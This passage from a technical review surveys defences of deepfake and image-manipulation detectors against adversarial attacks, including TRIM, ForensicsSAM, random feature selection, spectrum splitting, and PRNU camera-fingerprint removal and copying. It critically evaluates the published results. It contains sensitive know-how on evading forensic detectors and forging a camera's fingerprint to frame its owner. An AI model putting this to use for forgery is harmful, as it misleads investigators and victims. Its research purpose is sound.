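With TRIM, accuracy averaged 91.97% on ProGAN and 83.96% on GenImage across four detectors and six attacks. The next best defence on each dataset was a purifier, which scored 33.88 and 28.91 percentage points lower, respectively.

| Detector and dataset | No defence, clean | TRIM, clean | TRIM, six attacks | TRIM, AutoAttack | TRIM, PGD at 8/255 | TRIM, PGD at 1/255 |
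|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, ProGAN | 99.9 | 98.9 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 100 | 92.1 |
| UnivFD, ProGAN | 98.8 | 98.2 | 94.7 | 87.6 | 100 | 91.2 |
| FreqNet, ProGAN | 95.8 | 93.5 | 81.1 | 61.0 | 95.1 | 74.9 |
| NPR, ProGAN | 95.7 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 | 100 | 94.8 |
| CNNSpot, GenImage | 95.5 | 89.6 | 86.7 | 74.0 | 100 | 73.3 |
| UnivFD, GenImage | 91.8 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 72.0 | 100 | 57.8 |
| FreqNet, GenImage | 95.8 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 48.0 | 83.0 | 74.7 |
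| NPR, GenImage | 95.4 | 92.0 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 99.7 | 75.9 |

FreqNet had the weakest results, falling below chance under AutoAttack on GenImage. UnivFD scored only 60.3% on the same dataset under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The perfect scores under PGD are suspicious because the same detectors make mistakes on unattacked images. PGD uses the correct label to push every image towards the wrong answer, including images that the detector already got wrong. When TRIM reverses that answer, it recovers the correct label that the attacker supplied.

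This effect can be large on unfamiliar generators. With CNNSpot trained on ProGAN, TRIM correctly classified only 54.81% of unattacked GenImage pictures, but 100% of those attacked with PGD. A forger would usually do better by uploading the pictures unaltered than by running PGD on them. Zhang and colleagues describe TRIM's robustness as generalising surprisingly well, better than its clean accuracy does.

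### The adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested TRIM against two attacks meant to keep the entropy within the normal range. One was PGD with a budget of only 1/255, and the other was the Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence margin set to zero, so that it stops as soon as the detector errs. Averaged over the two attacks, accuracy was 14% to 37% with the entropy check alone and 58% to 91% with the full TRIM.

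In all eight rows of the table, PGD did more damage at 1/255 than at 8/255. But every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so an attacker limited to 8/255 could use the smaller perturbation. UnivFD's robust accuracy on GenImage at 8/255 is therefore at most 57.8%, even though the table shows 100%.

Both attacks target the undefended detector rather than the whole TRIM procedure, and they avoid the entropy check only because their perturbations are mild. An attacker who knew about TRIM would look for a perturbation that kept the entropy within bounds and made the detector give the same wrong answer on the altered copies. Gradients pass through blurring, cropping and mirroring, and an attacker can average over the random crops, much as Kayhan and Yan did for their audio purifier. Until someone runs such an attack, the adaptive results are best read as upper limits on TRIM's robustness.

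### When the alarm is false

If TRIM flags an unattacked image that the detector classified correctly, it replaces the right answer with a wrong one. Clean accuracy fell by a net 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points on ProGAN and 3.4 to 10.1 on GenImage. At least one in ten of FreqNet's correct answers on GenImage became an error.

Whether TRIM is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Without a defence, FreqNet classified 95.83% of unattacked GenImage pictures correctly, but only 0.09% of those attacked with PGD. With TRIM, it classified 85.72% of unattacked pictures and 83.02% of attacked ones correctly. At these rates, TRIM improves overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of incoming images carry such an attack. For CNNSpot on ProGAN, where false alarms are rarer, the threshold is about 1%.

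Reversal also gives forgers a new method of attack. They could make the detector so certain that a forgery is fake that the entropy falls below the lower bound, and TRIM would then call the forgery real. The published tests don't include this attack. Sending flagged images to a human analyst instead of reversing the verdict would remove the weakness and make false alarms less harmful, but it would take time and those images would no longer get an automatic answer.

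### The response to a median filter

Other researchers have tried to flag attacked images without deciding whether they are forged. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes one such attempt, which grew out of the team's entry to the ImageCLEF 2026 deepfake competition. For the competition, the team perturbed 1,002 generated faces by at most two grey levels, using 12 detectors to which they had full access. The attack also simulated JPEG compression and random resizing so that the perturbations would allow for such processing. At least 95% of the faces fooled 15 of 17 detectors, including four of the five that the attack had not used.

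Kim and colleagues then looked for a sign that would give such images away. They applied a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, and measured the change in the detector's score s:

shift = | s(filtered image) − s(image) |

The score here is the logit, the raw number that the detector converts into a probability. The choice matters because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to tell apart. In a pilot, one detector's logit moved by 31 on average for attacked images and by 0.85 for real ones. Recalculating the logits from rounded probabilities shrank the average for attacked images to 0.30, and the signal disappeared.

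They compared six detectors built on the same version of CLIP but fine-tuned in different ways. The table shows how well the shift separated attacked from unattacked images, measured by AUC. The JPEG column gives the range over all four kinds of image after compression at quality 80.

| Detector | Competition images | Other generated images | Face swaps | Reenacted faces | All four, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
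| Linear classifier only | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56–0.71 |
| LoRA (about 1% of weights) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.44–0.56 |
| All weights retrained | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.44–0.69 |
| GenD-CLIP | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60–0.65 |
| ForAda | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44–0.65 |
| EFFORT | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.58–0.79 |

Only EFFORT did well throughout, with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.98 on uncompressed images. Kim and colleagues had expected stronger signals from detectors that left more of CLIP unchanged. The results don't fit that expectation, since LoRA changes very little and did worse than retraining everything, while EFFORT changes the network heavily. The researchers suggest that EFFORT's way of splitting the weights may isolate the directions that attacks exploit, but they haven't tested this.

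EFFORT was also one of the 12 detectors that the competition images were designed to fool, which may have helped it reach 0.98. The perturbations in the next three columns came from attacks on other detectors, and EFFORT's AUC on those was 0.81 to 0.89. None of the attacks was designed to keep EFFORT's score steady under the filter. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attack aimed at EFFORT could plausibly fool both the detector and the warning signal at once.

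### Ordinary compression looks like an attack

The signal weakens sharply as JPEG compression increases. For face swaps, EFFORT's AUC was 0.85 at quality 95, 0.69 at quality 80 and 0.47, no better than chance, at quality 70. Combining four filters helped somewhat at quality 80 (0.74 instead of 0.68 in the main test), but no combination worked at quality 70 or below. Compression presumably erases the fine detail that the median filter would otherwise remove.

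A classifier that looks for attacked images can raise false alarms as well as miss attacks, as Kim and colleagues found in an earlier experiment. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the outputs of eight detectors changed, and trained a classifier on the 24 changes. It separated attacked from unattacked images with an AUC of 0.98. But when they recompressed 20 real images, the outputs changed in almost the same way as under attack.

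On the competition's test images, the false-alarm rate rose steadily as quality fell. It was 6.7% at an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, 23.0% between 70 and 80, and 87.2% below 50. (The team had to estimate the quality from block artefacts because the organisers didn't supply the images' history.)

Even the lowest of these rates is high for routine use. If one upload in a thousand were attacked, the analyst would have to examine about 67 unattacked images for every attacked one.

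Recompression can be confused with an attack because both change the same fine detail. An object classifier can work mostly without that detail, so a large shift in its output is a clearer sign of an attack.

A third signal failed differently. Kim and colleagues measured how far an image's features lay from those of typical images at five depths of a network. In a pilot with 100 images per category, this distance perfectly separated attacked images from the others, including recompressed ones. On the full test set it flagged nothing, and missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked images. The full set was much more varied than the pilot, so the cut-off learned from the pilot no longer worked.

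Other defences need the same kind of test. Zhang and colleagues compressed and blurred attacked images and found that TRIM still did much better than no defence. They don't report how often TRIM reverses correct answers on recompressed images that were never attacked. Its upper bound on entropy is a particular concern, because anything that makes the detector less confident can trigger a reversal.

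### Correcting the features after an alarm

A false alarm does less harm if it only changes how the detector processes the image. *ForensicsSAM* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for finding forged regions. It builds on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large public network for outlining objects. Developers often add small trainable modules to SAM and leave its weights unchanged. An attacker can therefore compute perturbations on the public network and use them against a forensic detector built on it, without ever seeing that detector.

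ForensicsSAM has one set of added modules for recognising forgeries and another for correcting attacked features. A separate small network, a ResNet-18, first estimates whether the image carries an attack. If its score exceeds 0.5, the correction modules switch on. Peng and colleagues trained these modules to make the features F_a of an attacked image match the features F_c of its clean original at five points in SAM:

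loss = sum over the five points of ( ‖F_a − F_c‖² + 1 − cos(F_a, F_c) )

The squared distance term brings the features closer together, and the cosine term aligns their directions. The team's earlier noise suppression module used a similar idea, but it altered the image itself and acted on every input.

Across ten datasets, the small network correctly classified 99.8% of clean images and at least 99.8% of attacked ones. It was trained on only one kind of attack, and the tests used four. The F1 score of the forgery masks (1 is perfect) fell from 0.753 on clean images to between 0.630 and 0.660 under attacks of 8 or 12 grey levels. Without the correction modules, the score was 0.246. The scores of three other detectors built on SAM fell from 0.57–0.63 to 0.24–0.39.

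Peng and colleagues also tried to mislead the ResNet-18 with noise computed on the public model from which they had developed it. The attempt failed, and the network labelled almost every image as attacked, including those that carried only this noise. Masks for those images still scored 0.672, so an unnecessary correction seems to lower the score far less than a reversed label does.

But the attacker in this test never had access to the trained ResNet-18. It is an ordinary, unprotected network, so someone with a copy could probably keep the correction switched off while attacking SAM. Peng and colleagues found that their forgery masks held up better than those of other methods on compressed, blurred and noisy images, but they don't report how often such images switched the correction on.

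ForensicsSAM correctly classified 81.7% of clean images as forged or unforged, but 100% of attacked ones. If all the attacked images were forgeries, a system could get the same perfect score by calling every image it flagged as attacked a forgery. Separate results for attacked but unforged photographs would show whether this explains the score.

### A separate class for attacked forgeries

In *Detecting anti-forensic deepfakes with identity-aware multi-branch networks*, Zhu and Long (2025) sort faces into three classes: real, forged, and forged with later processing to avoid detection. Their detector combines spatial and frequency traces with features from a face recognition network, because they reason that hiding a trace rarely restores a person's identity perfectly.

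On processed forgeries derived from FaceForensics++, the detector was 75.3% accurate according to the results table, though the text gives 70.3%. On those derived from Celeb-DF, it was 68.9% accurate. Eight other detectors scored between 2.4% and 26.3% on the two sets. The comparison may be unfair, because the detector needed examples of its third class to learn it, and the other detectors may not have been trained on any. Zhu and Long state that all the models were trained on the original datasets, which doesn't explain where those examples came from.

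Comparing two versions of their own system is more informative. When they trained it with only two classes, its recall on processed forgeries (the share it caught) was 21.8% lower, so forcing a network to put ordinary and processed forgeries in the same class may be part of the problem. PGD reduced the three-class detector's accuracy from 98.2% to 85.3% at a budget of 0.01 and to 64.9% at 0.04 (about 2.6 and 10 grey levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). Neither of two baseline detectors exceeded 48.9% at the smaller budget or 19.7% at the larger, though their accuracy was only about 70% without an attack. Zhu and Long also trained their own detector on PGD examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the third class.

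The third class also assumes that nobody attacks real photographs. Someone who wanted to discredit an authentic picture could add a perturbation so that the detector reports it as a disguised forgery. The label "attacked" alone would not show whether the photograph was genuine.

### Accepting only what looks pristine

All these methods need examples or known signs of an attack. Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2019), in *Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification*, instead modelled pristine images and treated everything else as suspect.

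An ordinary two-class detector assigns every possible image to one of its classes, even in regions of the image space without training examples. A detector trained on pristine and median-filtered photographs must therefore label a cartoon as one or the other, and its choice is more or less arbitrary. An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering a manipulated image so that it falls in such a region that the detector labels "pristine".

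A one-class detector, trained only on pristine images, learns a closed boundary around them and rejects everything outside. An attacker has to bring the manipulated image close to real pristine ones, which usually takes a larger change. But the training data contains no examples of the traces a median filter leaves, so the boundary fits poorly and the detector makes more mistakes when there is no attack.

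The one-and-a-half-class design combines a two-class detector with two one-class detectors, one for pristine images and one for manipulated images. A final one-class detector, trained on pristine images, takes the three outputs and accepts only combinations typical of pristine images. Other researchers first used this design against spam and malware.

Barni and colleagues built all four parts as support vector machines, an older type of classifier that adapts easily to a single class. The inputs are 686 steganalysis features, which resemble the rich models but use only differences between neighbouring pixels.

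They tested the design on resizing, median filtering and contrast enhancement, against an attacker who knew the complete system. They report that it was harder to attack than a two-class detector and lost almost no accuracy on unattacked images. This kind of test is more demanding than those used on TRIM or ForensicsSAM. TRIM's entropy bounds also enclose a region of normal behaviour, but they constrain only one number, which an attacker can bring into range by stopping the attack early.

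A closed boundary can't remove the separation limit, because the region it encloses must still contain the pristine images. A forger who can restore the missing trace within the budget can therefore produce an image that falls inside that region. Closing the boundary forces the forger to make the image match a pristine one instead of changing it just enough to reach the nearest gap, but for a faint trace that may still require a change of only a grey level or two.

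## Can randomised, split or different features keep the attacker from the trace?

An attacker with white-box access knows which image features the detector measures and designs the perturbation to alter them. Analysts have tried to prevent this by keeping the choice of features secret, dividing the features among several detectors, and using features that depend less on the fragile trace.

### Choosing features in secret

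*Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2018) starts from a large public set of features. Its experiments use the same type of 686 steganalysis features as the one-and-a-half-class detector. The analyst picks k of them at random, trains a detector on those alone, and keeps the choice secret. The attacker knows everything else, including the training images, but can't submit images to the detector to see how it classifies them. With k = 20 there are about 10³⁸ possible choices, far too many to guess. The attacker can instead attack a detector that uses all 686 features and hope that the perturbation also works on the secret one.

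Chen and colleagues analyse this attack with a simple model. The features of manipulated images vary around an average u and those of original images around −u, with the same Gaussian spread, described by a covariance matrix Σ. The best detector using all the features computes

ρ = wᵀv, where w = Σ⁻¹u

from the feature vector v, and reports a manipulation if ρ is positive. The smallest change that fools it moves v straight towards the decision boundary:

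v* = v − α × (wᵀv / ‖w‖²) × w

At α = 1 the attacked features lie exactly on the boundary, and a larger α pushes them past it.

A detector that uses only some of the features is affected by only part of this shift, and that part may be too short or point the wrong way. If the features are independent and equally variable, the direction stays right and only the length matters. For example, a full detector might use 300 such features, all equally informative, with each class average four standard deviations from its boundary. If the secret detector uses 30 of them, the formulas give the attack a success rate of about 60% at α = 1.2 and 90% at α = 2. The rate is at least 50% for any α of 1 or more. The smaller detector also misclassifies about 10% of unattacked images, while the full one misclassifies almost none.

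Correlation between features helps the analyst more. Suppose that manipulated images average +1 on feature A and +0.5 on feature B, originals average −1 and −0.5, both features have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The vector w is then proportional to (0.55, −0.40), because a high A is most suspicious when B is not equally high. The attack therefore lowers A and raises B, which makes a detector that uses only B more likely to flag the image. In simulations with 300 correlated features and a small k, the shift was often almost at right angles to the direction the attacker needed, so making it larger achieved little. The effect was strongest when the analyst first divided each feature by its standard deviation.

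Chen and colleagues then tested detectors of median filtering and of adaptive histogram equalisation, which enhances contrast separately in each part of a picture. Their pixel attack typically changed images by about half a grey level and always fooled the detectors that used all 686 features. Against detectors that used 20 random features, it succeeded in 29% to 59% of cases for median filtering and 36% to 55% for histogram equalisation, depending on how far it pushed images past the decision boundary. Without an attack, the 20-feature detectors missed at most 1.3% of manipulated images and raised almost no false alarms. These tasks don't need most of the features, since even a single random feature correctly identified about 70% to 80% of manipulated images.

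### An attacker who expects a random choice

An attacker who knows that the detector uses a random subset of the features needs only a perturbation that works on most subsets. Chen and colleagues tested this by training 50 or 100 detectors, each on its own random subset, and attacking their average. This attack was about as effective as the one on all the features, except for median filtering, where it was always less effective.

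The paper presents this as confirmation that the defence is secure. But the attack grew stronger as the number of detectors rose from 50 to 100, so it might do better with more. The attack also changed the feature vectors directly, and nobody has shown how well it would work on pixels. The ban on submitting images matters too, because a public detection service gives every user its verdicts, and a forger can use them to test several versions of an image.

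Secrecy also offers no protection against an attack that restores the missing trace, since every subset of the features then gives the wrong answer.

### Random features from deep networks

*Effectiveness of Random Deep Feature Selection for Securing Image Manipulation Detectors* (Barni, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2019) then tested the idea on two neural networks, which learn their own features. The shallow one has three convolutional layers, the first of them high-pass, and produces 1,728 features. The deep one has nine convolutional layers, with no high-pass constraint on the first, and produces 3,200. For each network, the researchers kept a random selection of features and retrained the final layers on it, repeating this with 50 selections.

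Their attacks on the original networks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, and they then tested the attacked patches on the retrained networks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with all features and with 30 random ones. Clean accuracy covers both original and manipulated patches, while the attacked patches were all manipulated ones. FGSM here is an iterative version of the one-step attack, and L-BFGS searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the network.

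| Network and task | Clean, all | Clean, 30 | FGSM, all | FGSM, 30 | L-BFGS, all | L-BFGS, 30 | PGD, all | PGD, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, resizing | 98.0 | 97.0 | 0.6 | 43.4 | 20.3 | 48.8 | 31.5 | 58.5 |
| Shallow, median filtering | 99.0 | 96.8 | 4.3 | 30.8 | 39.7 | 56.1 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| Shallow, histogram equalisation | 80.5 | 80.1 | 93.9 | 90.7 | 35.1 | 64.7 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
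| Deep, resizing | 100 | 92.7 | 75.2 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 70.7 | 89.8 | 81.8 |
| Deep, median filtering | 99.7 | 99.4 | 13.7 | 30.0 | 71.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 88.5 |
| Deep, histogram equalisation | 98.2 | 94.3 | 34.0 | 76.3 | 26.2 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 56.7 |

The "all" columns show the effect of retraining the final layers on a subset of the original training patches, without random selection. In eight of the 18 cases, this retraining alone kept accuracy under attack above 70%, and random selection made little difference or lowered it. In the other ten, random selection raised accuracy under attack by 14 to 43 percentage points, but only two ended above 60%. Accuracy on clean patches fell by 0.3 to 7.3 points.

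Replacing the final layers with a support vector machine was also enough in some cases, but it is an unreliable defence. With all features, accuracy on the deep network's resizing task under PGD was 90.6%. But the same replacement lowered the accuracy of the shallow network's median-filter detector under L-BFGS from 39.7% to 5.0%.

Barni and colleagues used weak attacks, which often changed pixels by about a quarter of a grey level or less. Such attacks tend to fail on any detector other than their target, as Li and colleagues showed for manipulation detectors. The table therefore probably overstates how well retraining and random selection would work against a determined forger. The attacker in these tests also didn't know about the defence. Barni and colleagues left stronger attacks and an informed attacker to future work.

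### Dividing the frequency spectrum

An analyst can also divide all the features among several detectors. In *D4*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2024) do this for generated images by splitting the frequency spectrum. They found that a network trained on a random 6% of an image's frequency coefficients still detected generated images well, while a network trained on a random subset of the pixels did not. The generators evidently leave traces throughout the spectrum, so each detector can work with only part of it.

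The shares should be equally robust, because an attacker will concentrate on the weakest detectors. Hooda and colleagues therefore run the Carlini-Wagner attack on generated images and give each frequency i a score:

score of i = average of (gradient at i × perturbation at i)

A high score means that a frequency is useful to an attacker. The researchers rank the frequencies by score and assign them in turn to four networks, so that each network receives a different quarter of the frequencies, with the rest set to zero. They adversarially train each network separately, then combine their outputs by vote.

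Each of the four networks receives different frequencies, so a change to one frequency affects only one network. If one network labelling an image "generated" is enough to flag it, the attacker has to fool all four. The frequency transform preserves the length of a perturbation, and the four parts don't overlap, so their squared lengths add up. If it takes a perturbation of length r to fool each network, it takes one of length √(4r²) = 2r to fool all four.

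Hooda and colleagues consider n equally robust networks that vote in this way and whose losses are roughly linear near the image. They prove that a perturbation of limited length succeeds against the vote in 1/n as many mutually perpendicular directions as against one of the networks alone. This makes a successful perturbation harder to find by trial and error, but an attacker with full access needs only one direction and can calculate it from the gradients.

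The proof also compares the group with a network that receives only a quarter of the spectrum, and a comparison with an undivided detector can give a quite different result. The ±1 fingerprint on a million pixels, for example, has a length of 1,000. If its strength is divided equally among four sets of frequencies, its length in each is 500. A detector for one set fails after a change of length 250, and all four fail after √(4 × 250²) = 500. A single detector that reads the whole fingerprint also withstands changes up to length 500, so splitting can't move the separation limit. Splitting can help only because ordinary networks fail well below that limit, for example by depending too heavily on a few frequencies.

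### Results without access to the detector

Hooda and colleagues tested the design with six black-box attacks. Each could query the detector 50,000 times per image and change pixels by about 6.6 grey levels on average (assuming the paper scales pixel values from 0 to 1). The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 generated bedroom images. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks generated images above real ones. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50% if the two kinds are equally common.

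| Detector | Average precision, clean | SurFree | HSJA | QEBA | Triangle | Boundary | SignOPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three networks reading pixels, adversarially trained | 100 | 91 | 23 | 97 | 18 | 19 | 43 |
| One network, whole spectrum, adversarially trained | 98 | 93 | 11 | 53 | 51 | 6 | 10 |
| Four networks, divided spectrum, adversarially trained | 93 | 28 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

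The most successful attack on the divided detector worked in 28% of cases, compared with 93% for the undivided one. The last two rows use the same training method, so the difference comes from the split or from having four networks instead of one. Testing four networks that all see the whole spectrum would separate these explanations.

The networks also have to be well matched. A version with three identical designs limited the SurFree attack to a 33% success rate, but one with three different designs offered no protection, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. The ranking of frequencies came from only one of those designs, so the shares may have been unequal for the others.

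None of these attackers exploited the split. In a test that Hooda and colleagues call adaptive, the attacker subtracts the average difference between the spectra of generated and real images, and average precision stayed at 92%. But that method targets frequency-based detectors in general, not this design in particular. An attacker who knew the design could rank and divide the frequencies in the same way, train four substitutes, and compute a perturbation that fools them all. Hooda and colleagues left white-box defence to future work. They also found that random noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowered average precision from 93% to 78%, so a forger can weaken detection somewhat without any queries.

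The larger drawback is that the divided detector generalises poorly. After training on images from one diffusion model, it reached an average precision of 70% and 79% on two other diffusion models, and only 59% to 67% on three GANs. Hooda and colleagues added an older detector trained on GAN images and flagged an image if either detector did. Average precision on the GANs rose to between 80% and 100%, but the attacks now succeeded in 54% to 67% of cases, up from 11% to 28%. Presumably, only the older, undefended detector had detected many of the fakes, so the attacker had to evade only that one.

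### Content features from CLIP

Detectors built on CLIP features depend less on the finest detail and generalise better across generators. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) reports that these features are largely independent of low-level forensic traces, and that a simple classifier using them needs only a few example images to recognise the output of many generators, including unfamiliar ones.

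Using CLIP features instead of convolutional ones doesn't stop white-box attacks. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) compared four convolutional detectors with four based on CLIP, using 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images. Three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image fooled all eight detectors every time, even at the weaker setting, where pixels typically changed by less than about four grey levels. A fourth attack, which added the same fixed pattern to every image, succeeded in more than 70% of cases on each detector.

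Perturbations against the convolutional detectors consisted mainly of medium and high frequencies, and those against the CLIP-based detectors mainly of medium and low ones. When De Rosa and colleagues filtered out the high frequencies, a CLIP-based detector performed best with a narrower range of frequencies than its convolutional counterpart needed. These differences help explain why attacks seldom transferred between the two families. Even the most successful transferred attacks succeeded less than 46% of the time at the weaker setting and less than 64% at the stronger one.

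Using one detector of each kind would therefore force an attacker to change both frequency ranges, which the RAID attacks, computed on both kinds at once, already do. Making CLIP's features more robust helps only partly, as Zhang and colleagues found with the adversarially tuned encoders. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* reaches a similar conclusion, and its attacks also fooled a commercial detection tool.

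Content features can't answer some forensic questions. A photograph shows the same scene regardless of which phone of a given model took it, or whether someone saved it as a JPEG once or twice. To identify the phone or detect the second save, an analyst has to read the trace.

### Statistics that current attacks leave alone

Shahjahan and colleagues keep the trace but measure a property of it that current attacks don't control. The periodic patterns that generators leave make a few frequency coefficients much larger than the rest, and kurtosis measures such outliers:

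kurtosis = average of (x − mean)⁴ / variance²

Kurtosis equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution. Suppose 1% of the values in a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 change to ±5. The variance rises by only 24%, but the kurtosis doubles to about 6. An attack that makes the variance look natural can therefore still leave a suspicious kurtosis.

The researchers added the mean, variance, skewness (a measure of asymmetry) and kurtosis of frequency coefficients to five older detectors, and tested them on images from Abdullah's adjusted generators. A detector called DCT, which already classified images by their frequency coefficients, improved the most. The most effective attack reduced the original version's recall on generated images by 88%, but the modified version's by only 10%. A detector that examines small patches improved much less: the same attack reduced its recall by 73% before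 the change and 59% after it.

D³, the CLIP-based detector, also improved, from an average accuracy of 80.1% to 93.4% over seven sets of attacked images, but kurtosis can hardly be the reason. The modified D³ derives one list of features each from the image, its shuffled patches and its noise residual. According to the published description, the new module applies the cosine transform across these three lists, which gives three numbers per feature, and calculates the four statistics from them. The kurtosis of three numbers is always 1.5, unless all three are equal. For 0, 1 and 5, for example, the deviations from the mean are −2, −1 and 3, so the variance is 14/3 and the average fourth power of the deviations is 98/3. Dividing the latter by the square of the variance gives 1.5.

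A constant can't help a detector distinguish images, yet accuracy on the StyleCLIP set rose from 79.6% with the first three statistics to 97.15% once the module included kurtosis. If both versions learned from the same images, the added StyleCLIP training data can't explain the rise either. The code may differ from the description, or the two training runs may have turned out differently by chance. Training each version several times would show whether the gain is real, but a single run took more than two weeks on a high-end graphics processor.

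The modified D³ gained little against pixel noise, with average precision on the RAID images rising from 0.857 to 0.8725. Such noise reduces image quality, but a forger may accept that loss.

Shahjahan and colleagues also tried a preliminary attack on the new statistics, adjusting generated images so that the kurtosis in each frequency band matched that of real photographs. This reduced the improved DCT detector's recall by about 30%, compared with 10% to 28% for the earlier attacks, which ignored kurtosis. Kurtosis therefore still helped against a first informed attack, though an attacker could match the skewness and the other statistics in the same way.

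## How are camera fingerprints protected against removal and copying?

Random feature selection is meant to give the analyst a secret that an attacker can't guess. The sensor's PRNU fingerprint already gives a camera's owner such a secret. The correlation test used to detect it needs no trained classifier, so an attacker can't exploit a badly learned decision boundary. But every photograph the owner publishes contains the fingerprint, so anyone who collects enough of them can estimate it too.

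An attacker who has taken an illegal picture may want to remove the fingerprint so that investigators can't link the picture to the camera. An attacker who wants to incriminate a camera's owner may instead copy the fingerprint, by estimating it from the owner's pictures and adding it to a picture from another camera. Removal leaves the analyst little to work with, since the picture now resembles one from an unknown camera, but copying adds material to the file that the analyst may be able to trace to its source.

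### Removing a fingerprint

Random pixel changes mostly cancel out in the correlation test, and shifting the whole picture doesn't defeat the standard version, which checks every possible shift. But an attacker who knows nothing about the fingerprint can often defeat the test by slightly rotating or distorting the picture, so that its pixels no longer line up with the sensor's cells.

*A Stress Test for Robustness of Photo Response Nonuniformity* (Martín-Rodríguez, Isasi-de-Vicente and Fernández-Barciela, 2023) tests nine ways of disguising a picture's source without access to the camera, including added noise, denoising, small geometric distortions and combinations of these. The researchers used 2,057 photographs from six phones, none newer than 2016. They built each phone's fingerprint from 20 photographs and matched the rest to the most similar fingerprint. Without an attack, 9% of the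 matches were wrong. All nine methods raised that rate, and the most effective brought it close to 83.3%, the error rate for guessing among six phones.

A method based on rotation produced an error rate of 78%. But when the researchers also built the reference fingerprints from rotated pictures, the rate fell to 10%. The rotation had evidently moved the fingerprint without erasing it. Investigators who have several pictures disguised in the same way can therefore tell that one camera took them. They might also recover the link to a known camera by trying small rotations as well as shifts, but the study didn't examine this.

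The most effective method combined geometric distortion with noise and kept the image quality acceptable. Geometric distortions can far exceed the usual perturbation budget without being noticeable, since moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a pixel's value by 100 grey levels. A detector proven robust to perturbations of up to 8/255 would have no guarantee against them. Videos were harder to disguise because the analyst can combine evidence from many frames, but Martín-Rodríguez and colleagues report that the same method still made identification almost useless.

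### The triangle test

A copied fingerprint contains more than the fingerprint. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, start from the way a forger estimates it, which is some form of average over the residuals of N public photographs:

forger's estimate = (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_N) / N

Averaging the residuals weakens their random noise and traces of the scene but doesn't remove them, so the forged picture contains a faint copy of the noise from every photograph the forger used. A genuine new photograph from the same camera would not contain these copies.

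The owner can look for this noise by correlating the residual W_J of the suspicious picture J with the residual W_I of a public photograph I. Some correlation is normal, because both pictures contain the fingerprint. If they share nothing else, their correlation should be roughly the product of each residual's correlation with the fingerprint. Two residuals that each correlate with it at 0.1 should correlate with each other at about 0.01. The full prediction is

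ĉ = corr(W_I, I × K̂) × corr(W_J, J × K̂) × μ / q²

Here K̂ is the owner's own estimate of the fingerprint, made from pictures the forger can't have used, and q is its quality, with 1 for a perfect estimate. The factor μ allows for the content of the two pictures, which share more of the fingerprint if their bright areas coincide. The two residuals and the fingerprint are the corners of the triangle that gives the test its name. The owner concludes that the forger used I if

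corr(W_I, W_J) − λ × ĉ > t

with the slope λ and the threshold t fitted to photographs that the forger can't have used.

A simplified calculation shows why a larger collection helps the forger. Suppose every residual correlates with the fingerprint at 0.1, and the forger averages N photographs and plants the resulting fingerprint at its natural strength. Each photograph supplies 1/N of the average, so its noise raises its correlation with the forgery by about 1/N. The owner expects a correlation of 0.01 but measures about 0.06 if the forger used 20 photographs, 0.02 with 100, and 0.011 with 1,000. Chance alone moves a correlation over a million pixels by about 0.001, which is enough to hide the increase at 1,000 photographs. Remnants of the scene make the owner's prediction less exact, so the real test fails with fewer photographs than this.

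Goljan and colleagues copied the fingerprint of one Canon camera into six pictures from another and calibrated the test on 669 photographs the forger had not used. The table gives the range over the six pictures. The middle columns show the share of the forger's source photographs that the test identified, at two false-alarm rates. The last column covers a forger who plants the same fingerprint in two pictures, which lets the owner compare the forgeries without having any of the source photographs.

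| Photographs the forger used | Sources found, 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Sources found, 1 in 10,000 | Pairs of forgeries found, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 95–100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 40–98% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 6–61% | 40–85% |

The lowest rates in every column came from a picture that was more than a quarter overexposed sky, which carries no fingerprint.

An owner who tests 1,000 public photographs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% should expect one false hit, so a single hit proves little. Pooling the results of many photographs gives stronger evidence. For one of the six pictures, with 100 source photographs, testing each photograph individually detected 48% of them. When the owner pooled 40 candidates, about half of which the forger had used, the detection rate rose to 99%.

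*An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack* (Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi, 2018) improved pooling by treating positive and negative deviations differently, since the traces the forger leaves can only raise the correlation. The improvement was clearest in hard cases, with many source photographs and a small picture under test. *Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* (Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues, 2018) reported that a forger who estimates the fingerprint differently can greatly reduce the pooled test's accuracy.

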